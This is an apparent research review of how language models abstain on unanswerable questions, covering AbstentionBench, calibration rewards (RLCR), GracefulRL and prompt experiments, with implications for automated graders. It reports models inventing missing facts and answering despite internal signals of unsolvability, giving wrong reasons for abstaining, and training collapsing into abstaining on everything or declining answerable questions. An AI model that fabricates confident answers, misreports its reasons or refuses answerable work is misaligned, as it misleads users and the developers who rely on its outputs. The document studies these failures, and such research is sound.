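*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, measures whether a model abstains when a question has no definite answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some concern unsolved problems or events after the model's training, and others contain false premises, depend on personal opinion or leave out necessary details. The researchers made three of the datasets by removing essential information from ordinary mathematics and science questions.

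The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when it should. Among 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, Qwen2.5-32B had the highest average recall, at 71%. Across datasets, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Most models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

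Larger models did not do noticeably better. Recall was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of post-training. The table shows average accuracy on answerable questions and average abstention recall for two model sizes.

| Training completed | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
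|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference optimisation | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference optimisation raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, although the same kind of training makes models more confident in their wrong answers. These findings are compatible because a model can learn to decline recognisable kinds of unanswerable question and still be overconfident about the questions it answers. Tülu's training data also included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have inflated its recall.

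The final stage lowered average recall by only one or two points. Supervised fine-tuning, however, sharply reduced the 8B model's recall on questions that lack necessary context. This is more worrying for grading, because these questions resemble grading items without the evidence needed for a verdict. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few of them.

Training models to reason at length had a much larger effect. Recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 46% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the reasoning model trained from it, and from 71% in Qwen2.5-32B to 43% in its reasoning version, s1.1. The "24%" in the paper's summary is the average fall in percentage points, which is about a third of the starting recall. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training is meant to help with.

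Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers make models favour definite replies. Their two reasoning models provide only indirect evidence, because both learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models. Longer reasoning usually made s1.1 more accurate, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. Changing how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned had no consistent effect on abstention.

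A system prompt telling models to reply "I don't know" when they lacked enough evidence raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. The researchers doubt that prompting fixes the underlying weakness. The benchmark's grader may also have affected the results, because its prompt included whether abstention was the desired response.

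### Reasoning models that detect a problem and answer anyway

Reasoning models sometimes express doubt while working on an unanswerable question and then give a definite answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* by giving five open reasoning models mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. Although the prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. Otherwise, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

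The researchers then trained a linear probe on each model's activations to distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy was above 80% for most models. This shows that the activations contained information about whether the problem was solvable, but not that the model used that information to choose its answer.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Models abstained at some point in more than half of the cases where they would otherwise have reached the token limit. They could often also explain what was wrong with the problem, but this is weaker evidence because asking for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

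One method monitors these internal signals and encourages the model to abstain. It raised abstention from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. Developers who run an open-weight grader could try a similar probe to detect items with missing evidence, but a probe trained on mathematics problems may not work on other material.

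### Rewarding accurate confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model has no reason to report its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence, c, and receives

R = y − (c − y)²

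where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, this penalty averages p(1 − p) + (c − p)², as the section on measurement showed, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward for an answer is therefore highest when the model reports the true probability that the answer is right, c = p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

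With some other proper scoring rules, the model could earn more by giving an answer it knew to be false. If the reward used log loss instead of the squared penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. The squared penalty prevents this because it is never larger than 1, the reward for being right.

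Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked evidence, as a grader may. The table compares the results of RLCR and ordinary training on HotpotQA and six other datasets. For models not trained with RLCR, the researchers added a request for confidence at test time.

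| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

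After the model was trained for correctness alone, its accuracy and ECE added up to 100%, which suggests that it reported almost complete confidence in every answer. The AUROC of 0.50 confirms that its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still lower than the pretrained model's, but only because it answered more questions correctly.

RLCR made the model's confidence useful on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks, where ECE was still 0.21. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding a short stage of supervised training on examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further but reduced accuracy outside mathematics.

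Several teams have since developed related methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compares RLCR with three other methods that train answers and confidence together, and with one that trains confidence only after the model has learned to answer.

### Rewarding abstention without making it universal

RLCR produces a confidence score, but the developer still has to choose a threshold for abstaining. A more direct approach is to reward abstention during training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. If we call the intermediate value t, this is the scoring scale from the theory section, under which a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

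Under standard reinforcement learning, this reward can produce a model that abstains on everything. Early in training, the success rate of the model's attempts may be below t. Abstaining then earns more on average, so training makes it more common. Soon the model makes so few attempts that it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as the probability of abstaining approaches 1.

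They first demonstrated this with a small neural network in a maze, where the agent could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. At a fallback reward of 0.1, the agent almost stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always retreated. The language model Qwen3-1.7B showed the same collapse on mathematics problems when abstaining earned 0.4.

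Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises

J = (1 − t) × ln P(success) + t × ln(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so training gives each success more weight. This keeps the training signal for solving the problem strong even when the model abstains nearly all the time.

However, the new objective does not reproduce Chow's rule exactly. Suppose a model attempts a question a fraction a of the time, and its attempts succeed with probability s. Then P(success) is a × s, and P(error) is a × (1 − s). J is highest when a = (1 − t)/(1 − s), or when a = 1 if s is at least t. A model that maximised J would therefore always attempt questions above the threshold, as Chow's rule requires, but would also sometimes attempt questions below it. With t at 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, it would attempt the question 22% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it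 would never attempt it.

In the main experiment, Arora and colleagues trained each language model on mathematics with five values of t at once. Each value had a matching instruction in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the model's success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

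The model achieved this by abstaining on nearly three quarters of the problems, or possibly more. Its success rate was at most 17.8%, so at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. Applying Chow's rule perfectly with t at 0.8 would have kept the expected share of wrong answers to a fifth or less.

GracefulRL also had more successes and fewer errors than RLCR with a confidence threshold, at both model sizes tested. RLCR is still more flexible in that a developer can choose the threshold after training.

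The learned caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the 4B model's F1 score, which balances missed abstentions against unnecessary ones, rose from 0.47 with a less cautious instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. A standard post-trained model of the same size scored 0.59.

In some tasks, rewarding a fallback can improve success as well. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game, and gave it partial credit for surviving without finishing. With a fallback reward of 0.5, the model completed 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained without this reward. They suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to complete. Standard reinforcement learning with the same fallback reward produced a model that never won a game and never hit a mine.

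### Applying these methods to graders

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes close to training a grader. It trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and on versions of them in which the model evaluates its own answers, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy.

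Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce overconfidence, depending on the training examples. It minimises log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so if the examples are verdicts labelled right or wrong, training pushes the model to learn how often such verdicts are right. Ordinary examples of helpful answers don't include this information, and may teach the model to sound certain about facts it hasn't learned.

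RLCR could also be used to train graders, with y set to 1 when the verdict matches the reference label. The grader would then learn to estimate the probability that its verdict matches the label, even when the label is wrong. Its confidence could also become inaccurate on a task where the share of correct answers differs from that in the training data, as happens with recalibration.

Rewarding abstention is harder for a grader that chooses between two verdicts, because abstaining can score higher than answering only if t is above 0.5, as explained in the theory section. If a grader is right 60% of the time at the start of training and t is 0.75, abstaining on every item would immediately score higher than answering every item. The same condition led to collapse in the maze. Developers who train graders this way should monitor coverage throughout training.

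## Controlled experiments: adding an "unknown" option and stating the cost of errors

Developers who cannot retrain a grader can change its prompt by adding an "unknown" option or stating the penalty for a wrong answer. Several experiments have tested these changes while keeping the questions the same. Adding a way to abstain strongly affected models' behaviour, but stating the penalty had little effect on small models. All the models in these experiments were answering questions rather than grading answers, so the results apply to graders only by analogy.

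### An extra option on true/false questions

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems with and without an "Unknown" option. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and its current version uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In each problem, the model reads some facts and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. The researchers took 500 problems from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that take up to 20 steps to solve, and 500 from FOLIO, a set in ordinary English. In each sample, half the conclusions were true and half were false, so "Unknown" was never the right answer.

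Adding an "Unknown" option cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, to 59.5%, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a fifth option to four sets of exam questions, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The smaller drop isn't entirely reassuring, because GPT-5.4-nano got about half the questions wrong on LogiQA, a set of civil-service reasoning questions, and chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of them.

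Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate", "I don't know" and two irrelevant words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The synonyms made no significant difference, and the irrelevant words changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever it is called.

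The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. On FLD, the models were told to determine whether the conclusion was "true or false" when they had two options, and "true, false, or undetermined" when they had three, even when the third option was "Cerulean". They could therefore work out that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". The instruction for the exam questions did not change, which may be one reason the fifth option had so little effect there.

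The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used the models through a partner company that runs them on its own hardware, and report that the models' performance was "very different" from that of the public versions. The researchers are still investigating why.

### Whether the models could have answered

To find out whether the models could solve the problems they had abstained on, Ling and colleagues posed each one again without the option to abstain. The models got 66% of these problems right, where guessing would give 50%. If a model can solve a share α of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is α + (1 − α)/2. An accuracy of 66% gives an α of about 32%, so by this estimate the models could solve about a third of the problems they had abstained on.

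The true share may be lower, because the second prompt did more than remove an option. It gave the model another try, and included its first attempt and an instruction to pay more attention. It also implied that an answer existed, through a statement that the problem could "be reasoned out based on objective factors".

The results also varied widely, from 52.5% to 83.4%, depending on the model and problem set. The lowest figure was for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it had abstained most, on 69.4% of the problems. The paper calls this the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model abstained on more problems than it had previously answered correctly. But on a second attempt, its accuracy on those problems was no better than chance, as we would expect if it had good reason to abstain.

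In a separate test, the researchers asked the models why they had abstained. The models could reply that the problem had been too difficult for them or that it was objectively unanswerable. They chose the second reply in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. The original instruction had defined the third option as "undetermined", so the models were partly repeating their first reply, but the reason they gave was still wrong. Similarly, a grader that reports missing evidence may have failed to use evidence it was given. A developer who trusted the report would then look for more evidence when they needed a better grader.

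### Whether the answer was there and then lost

Ling and colleagues use two kinds of evidence to argue that the models often reach the right answer and then override it at the last moment.

One test checked which conclusion the models' written reasoning supported, using a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. That conclusion differed from the correct answer in 34.4% of cases without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. The models' own accuracy fell much further, so adding the option seemed to harm their reasoning less than their answers.

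However, this average includes many problems on which the models did not abstain. When they did abstain, their reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases, to the wrong one in 37.4%, and to neither in the rest. The difference between right and wrong is not statistically significant, according to the paper's appendix.

The reasoning on these problems had also deteriorated. In one FLD puzzle, GPT-5.4-nano had to decide whether "Kendra is presidential". Without the "unknown" option, it combined five facts into a complete proof. With the option, it identified a claim about a greenbottle that the proof depended on, found no single fact that stated it, and answered "Unknown". It stopped reasoning before it reached the answer, so it was not overriding an answer it had already found.

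The other test examined the internal layers of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers. The researchers used a "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would rate most likely if processing stopped there. They measured how much the extra option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" relative to the two other answers. Over the last eight layers, the average increase was 13.9 in the version with supervised fine-tuning, 4.7 in the pretrained version and 0.6 in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. In earlier layers, the relative log-probability hardly rose.

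This suggests that supervised fine-tuning makes models more likely to choose "Unknown", but it does not show that they had already found the right answer. The test measured only the relative probability of "Unknown", not whether the middle layers correctly favoured "true" or "false". Some increase in that probability was also inevitable, because only one of the two prompts mentioned "Unknown".

Tests on Google's Gemma 4 models suggest that fine-tuning plays a part, at least in small models. Instruction tuning raised abstention considerably in the two smallest models but made little difference in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions. Ling and colleagues suggest that the training examples reward abstention equally whether a question is unanswerable or merely too hard, so the model cannot learn the difference.

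Despite these problems, the abstentions were informative. When the researchers added 600 problems whose correct label was "Unknown", the models chose that label for 85.1% of them, compared with 34.5% of the answerable problems. The share of abstentions that are correct therefore depends on how common unanswerable problems are. At these rates, 71% of abstentions would be on unanswerable problems if those made up half of the set, but only 22% if they made up a tenth.

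### When the option is worth having

Accuracy gives no credit for avoided errors, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the "Unknown" option did harm. If, as before, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the published figures show how large L must be for the option to raise the score.

Without the option, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4 of every 100 FLD problems right and therefore 21.6 wrong. With it, the model got 53.0 right and abstained on 42.4, which leaves 4.6 wrong. The option cost 25.4 right answers and removed 17.0 wrong ones, so it raises the score when

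17.0 × L > 25.4, or L > 1.5

GPT-5.4-nano lost 38.7 right answers per 100 problems and avoided 30.7 wrong ones, which gives a break-even penalty of about 1.3. The table shows the same calculation for all three models on both sets.

| Model and problem set | Right per 100, without → with option | Wrong per 100, without → with option | Abstained per 100 | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 → 53.0 | 21.6 → 4.6 | 42.4 | 1.5 |
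| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 → 23.2 | 38.1 → 7.4 | 69.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 → 54.1 | 23.5 → 7.3 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 → 75.4 | 13.0 → 5.2 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 → 72.0 | 15.8 → 5.8 | 22.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 → 79.2 | 12.0 → 5.4 | 15.4 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that every reply is either an answer or an abstention. This is nearly true, since only 7 of the 3,000 problem-and-model pairs lacked a usable reply in one of the two conditions. It also gives a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" the same penalty.

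All six break-even penalties are between 1.2 and 1.5. The lowest value we could reasonably expect is about 1, which is the break-even penalty for a model that abstains only when it would otherwise have guessed between the two options. DeepSeek abstained on 42.4 problems and lost 25.4 right answers, as if it would have been right on 60% of those problems. It was right on 92% of the FLD problems it still answered, so the option separated the harder problems from the easier ones reasonably well.

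With an error penalty of 3, the "unknown" option would have raised DeepSeek's FLD score from 13.6 to 39.2 per 100 problems and GPT-5.4-nano's from −52.4 to 1.0. With a penalty of 1, it would have lowered both scores by about 8. A developer who cared only about accuracy would remove the option, while one who considered errors three times as important as right answers would keep it.

These figures also give another estimate of how many declined problems the models could have solved. Averaged over the six rows, the lost right answers amount to 57% of the abstentions, compared with the 66% accuracy on the second attempt. The encouraging second prompt may explain the difference. If the option did not affect accuracy on the other problems, the models could solve only about 15% of the problems they declined, and guessing would account for the rest of the lost right answers.

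### Telling four large models what errors cost

An "unknown" option alone does not specify how cautious the model should be. Kalai and colleagues tested whether a stated scoring rule could do this, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of late 2025. Some prompts contained only the question, while others added a rule that set the credit for abstaining, t, at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, corresponding to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

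They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answered the question twice and checked whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it returned the first, and otherwise it abstained. When the rule was never to abstain, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

The table gives average scores without and then with this consistency check.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
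|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the rule was stated, the check helped all four models at every penalty.

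The table also shows the effect of the rule by itself. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the scores without the check by amounts ranging from 3 points per hundred questions for Gemini to 20 for Grok. When told never to abstain, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Its two scores without a rule imply that it had got 30% wrong and abstained on 33%, so there were many skipped questions on which it could guess.

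All four models abstained more as t rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the scores, which range from −0.05 for Gemini to −0.31 for GPT-5 at a penalty of 3, and from −1.01 for Claude to −1.50 for Gemini at a penalty of 9. A score of −1.50 means that the model answered at least 17 of every 100 questions wrongly, even though it was instructed in the prompt to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be right.

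### Telling smaller models what errors cost

A model that abstains more often when told the cost of errors may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than to the cost. Moon varied the two independently to separate their effects. The main experiment put 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the versions came from different stages of post-training.

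The basic prompt used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", and then stated the credit for abstaining. Another version added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often models abstained under each prompt and also includes results for three larger models.

| Prompt | Average of the 12 versions | Phi-4 (14B) | Qwen3-14B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
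|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Rule, t = 0.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 66% |
| Rule, t = 0.75 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 67% |
| Rule, t = 0.9 | 19% | 14% | 19% | 66% |
| Added line, no rule | 54% | 18% | 42% | 57% |
| Rule and added line, t = 0.5 | 93% | 38% | 63% | 79% |
| Rule and added line, t = 0.75 | 91% | 40% | 66% | 80% |
| Rule and added line, t = 0.9 | 92% | 41% | 66% | 80% |

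At t = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention among the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Abstention could not have risen much above 93%, but that limit does not explain the result, because without the line abstention had ample room to rise and the same increase in t lowered it by 5.5 points. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B also had room to abstain more, but their rates rose by only about 3 points.

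Other changes of wording had much larger effects than the threshold. At t = 0.75, the 12 versions abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated the rule as a penalty for errors, and on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. They abstained on 55% when a line in the prompt allowed "I don't know" without mentioning any threshold.

Some decisions broke the rule whatever the model's confidence. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure. On the prompt without the added line, models did the reverse at least once across five thresholds on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model. Stating the threshold might change a model's confidence, which would make some of these reversals consistent with the rule, but a developer still could not rely on the threshold to control abstention.

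To follow the rule, a model must estimate its probability of being right and compare it with t. Moon tested the comparison step by supplying the probability. Moon showed the model a question, its own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", followed by the scoring rule. The model then either gave the answer or abstained.

At 80%, it should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell between these two thresholds, and subtracted any fall in cases where the right choice was the same at both. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored t would score 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

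The score understates the response of models that shift gradually from abstaining to answering. Such a model could score only 0.22 even if its thresholds were correct. The switching points show the problem more directly. The final version of OLMo 3 7B became more likely to answer than to abstain at a supplied probability of 55% when t was 0.5, and at 68% when t was 0.9. It used the supplied number, but its threshold rose by only 13 points when the stated threshold rose by 40.

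Some models did better without a real question. When the prompt mentioned only an unspecified quiz question and candidate answer, the average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with real questions, in a smaller test of 20 items. But how often it abstained on its own answers barely changed with t, so it could apply a threshold to a supplied probability but did not reliably do so unprompted.

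Two other 2026 studies, as Moon summarises them, also found that the size of the penalty had little influence. In RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, abstention rates barely changed as the stated penalty varied. In I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues, models were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors, although the two can create identical incentives. Moon suggests that models respond to whether the prompt rewards abstention at all, rather than to the size of the reward.

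### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can collect an answer and a confidence for every question and apply the threshold in code, rather than rely on the model to decide when to abstain. Moon did this with P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is true, recalibrated by isotonic regression. The code kept the answer if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold t and replaced it with an abstention otherwise.

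The table compares this method with the prompt that included the rule and the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions. Scores are per 100 questions, with t points for each abstention, so a model that always abstained would score 50, 75 and 90.

| Threshold | Questions answered, prompt | Questions answered, external threshold | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, external threshold | Score, prompt | Score, external threshold |
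|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 89.5 | 90.1 |

With the external threshold, the models answered fewer questions as t rose, which the method guarantees. At t = 0.5 the threshold clearly did better than the prompt alone, which had made the models decline many questions they could have raised their scores by answering. At higher values of t the differences were tiny, and at 0.75 the result was compatible with no difference. When both methods answered the same number of questions, selecting them by P(True) was not clearly better, so the benefit at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

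These results calibrated the confidence for each question using labels from other questions in the same set of 500. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects, the method answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored 7.1 points below the prompt, which was also worse than always abstaining. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the prompt by 10.4 points at t = 0.5. Afrin and Shihab found the same weakness in recalibrating graders with labels borrowed from other tasks.

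The number of labels matters too. On OLMo 3 7B at t = 0.75, an external threshold fitted on 100 labelled questions from a separate training set did worse than always abstaining, while one fitted on 200 did slightly better. Without recalibration, the results were far worse, because the model gave "True" a high probability for many wrong answers.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using examples with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

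Training on four thresholds instead of two made OLMo 3 answer fewer questions as the threshold t rose, but the short-reply instruction still cancelled this effect. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher at the unseen threshold of 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. The poor results on OLMo 3 therefore do not show that models in general cannot learn to follow a threshold.

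### Changing a model's internal confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence affects whether models abstain, whereas Moon's results might suggest that the two have little to do with each other. They used larger models than Moon did, testing GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to a four-option format.

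The researchers first required the models to choose an answer, which gave a measure of confidence unaffected by the option to abstain. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer among its options.

The researchers modelled the probability of abstaining as

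P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ turns any number into a probability and difficulty is based on GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 attempts at the question. Where the expression in brackets equals zero, the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, so this point shows the confidence threshold the model is implicitly using. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on abstention as the alternatives they considered, such as a question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant information.

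Low confidence might accompany abstention without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They recorded the model's activations on 25 correctly answered questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and on 25 where the preference was weak. They subtracted one average from the other to get a "steering vector", which they added to the activations on new questions. Steering towards high confidence made Gemma abstain less, and steering towards low confidence made it abstain more. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a change in confidence rather than in the threshold for abstaining.

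The experiment shows that the signal influences abstention, but it may not show that the signal is confidence alone. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. In one group, these probabilities averaged 64% and 12%, and in the other, 29% and 27%. The vector may therefore also encode a direct preference for or against the abstention option.

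The models' stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so models may base some of their abstentions on a less reliable signal than developers could get from the token probabilities.

In the last phase, the models were prompted to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but the rate could be badly wrong. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. With four options, the best one should have at least a 25% chance of being right, so the model should never have abstained.

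### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can base its abstentions on confidence without using the threshold in its prompt. For example, it might abstain on the same number of questions at every threshold, always choosing those it is least certain about. Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment tested how confidence affects abstention, while Moon's main experiment tested how the threshold does.

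The studies do disagree about whether models respond to a stated threshold, and the size of the models may explain much of this.

| Study | Models | Questions | Did abstention rise with the stated threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading commercial models | Short answers | Yes, but too little at 0.75 and 0.9 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | 27 to 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o | Four options | Yes, but GPT-4o abstained far too often at 0.1 |
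| Moon | 3 to 32 billion parameters | Short answers | Hardly or not at all |

The best comparison is Moon's test of four small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, using Kalai and colleagues' prompts. None of the four abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the commercial models did. The prompt wording was the same and the questions were similar, so the difference probably comes from the models. When Moon supplied the probability, the larger version also responded more to the threshold than the smaller one in three model families.

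Size may not be the cause, since the commercial models were also trained differently and reasoned before answering. Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions, and its abstention rate rose from 35% to 38% between the two thresholds, well within the margin of error. This suggests that reasoning alone is not enough, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

Prompt design also matters. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer, rate their confidence and then compare it with the threshold, whereas Moon's main prompts left all three steps to the model. According to Moon, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that leading models made better decisions when the prompt separated these steps. Researchers would have to run both kinds of prompt on the same range of models to distinguish the effects of size, training and prompt design.

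### Pass/fail grading

Ling and colleagues' logic problems are the closest of these tasks to grading, because a grader that checks a claim against a source also reads some text and decides whether a conclusion holds. If small graders behave like the models in that experiment, adding "cannot determine" to a pass/fail prompt will remove many correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. The option is therefore likely to help only when a wrong verdict does more harm than a right one does good.

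The break-even penalty is higher if abstentions also lose points. Suppose a right verdict earns one point and each abstention loses half a point because a human must check the problem. DeepSeek's 42.4 abstentions per 100 FLD problems would then lose 21.2 points, and its break-even penalty would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. GPT-5.4-nano's would rise from 1.3 to 2.4. This calculation gives no credit for the human verdict, so it overstates the break-even penalties if that verdict is useful.

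Stating these penalties in the prompt is unlikely to make a small grader abstain at the right rate. A developer can test this by running the same labelled items with two different stated penalties. At the higher penalty, the grader should abstain on more items, including every item it abstained on at the lower one. It should also score higher than it would by abstaining on every item. Even the four commercial models failed this last test at the higher penalties.

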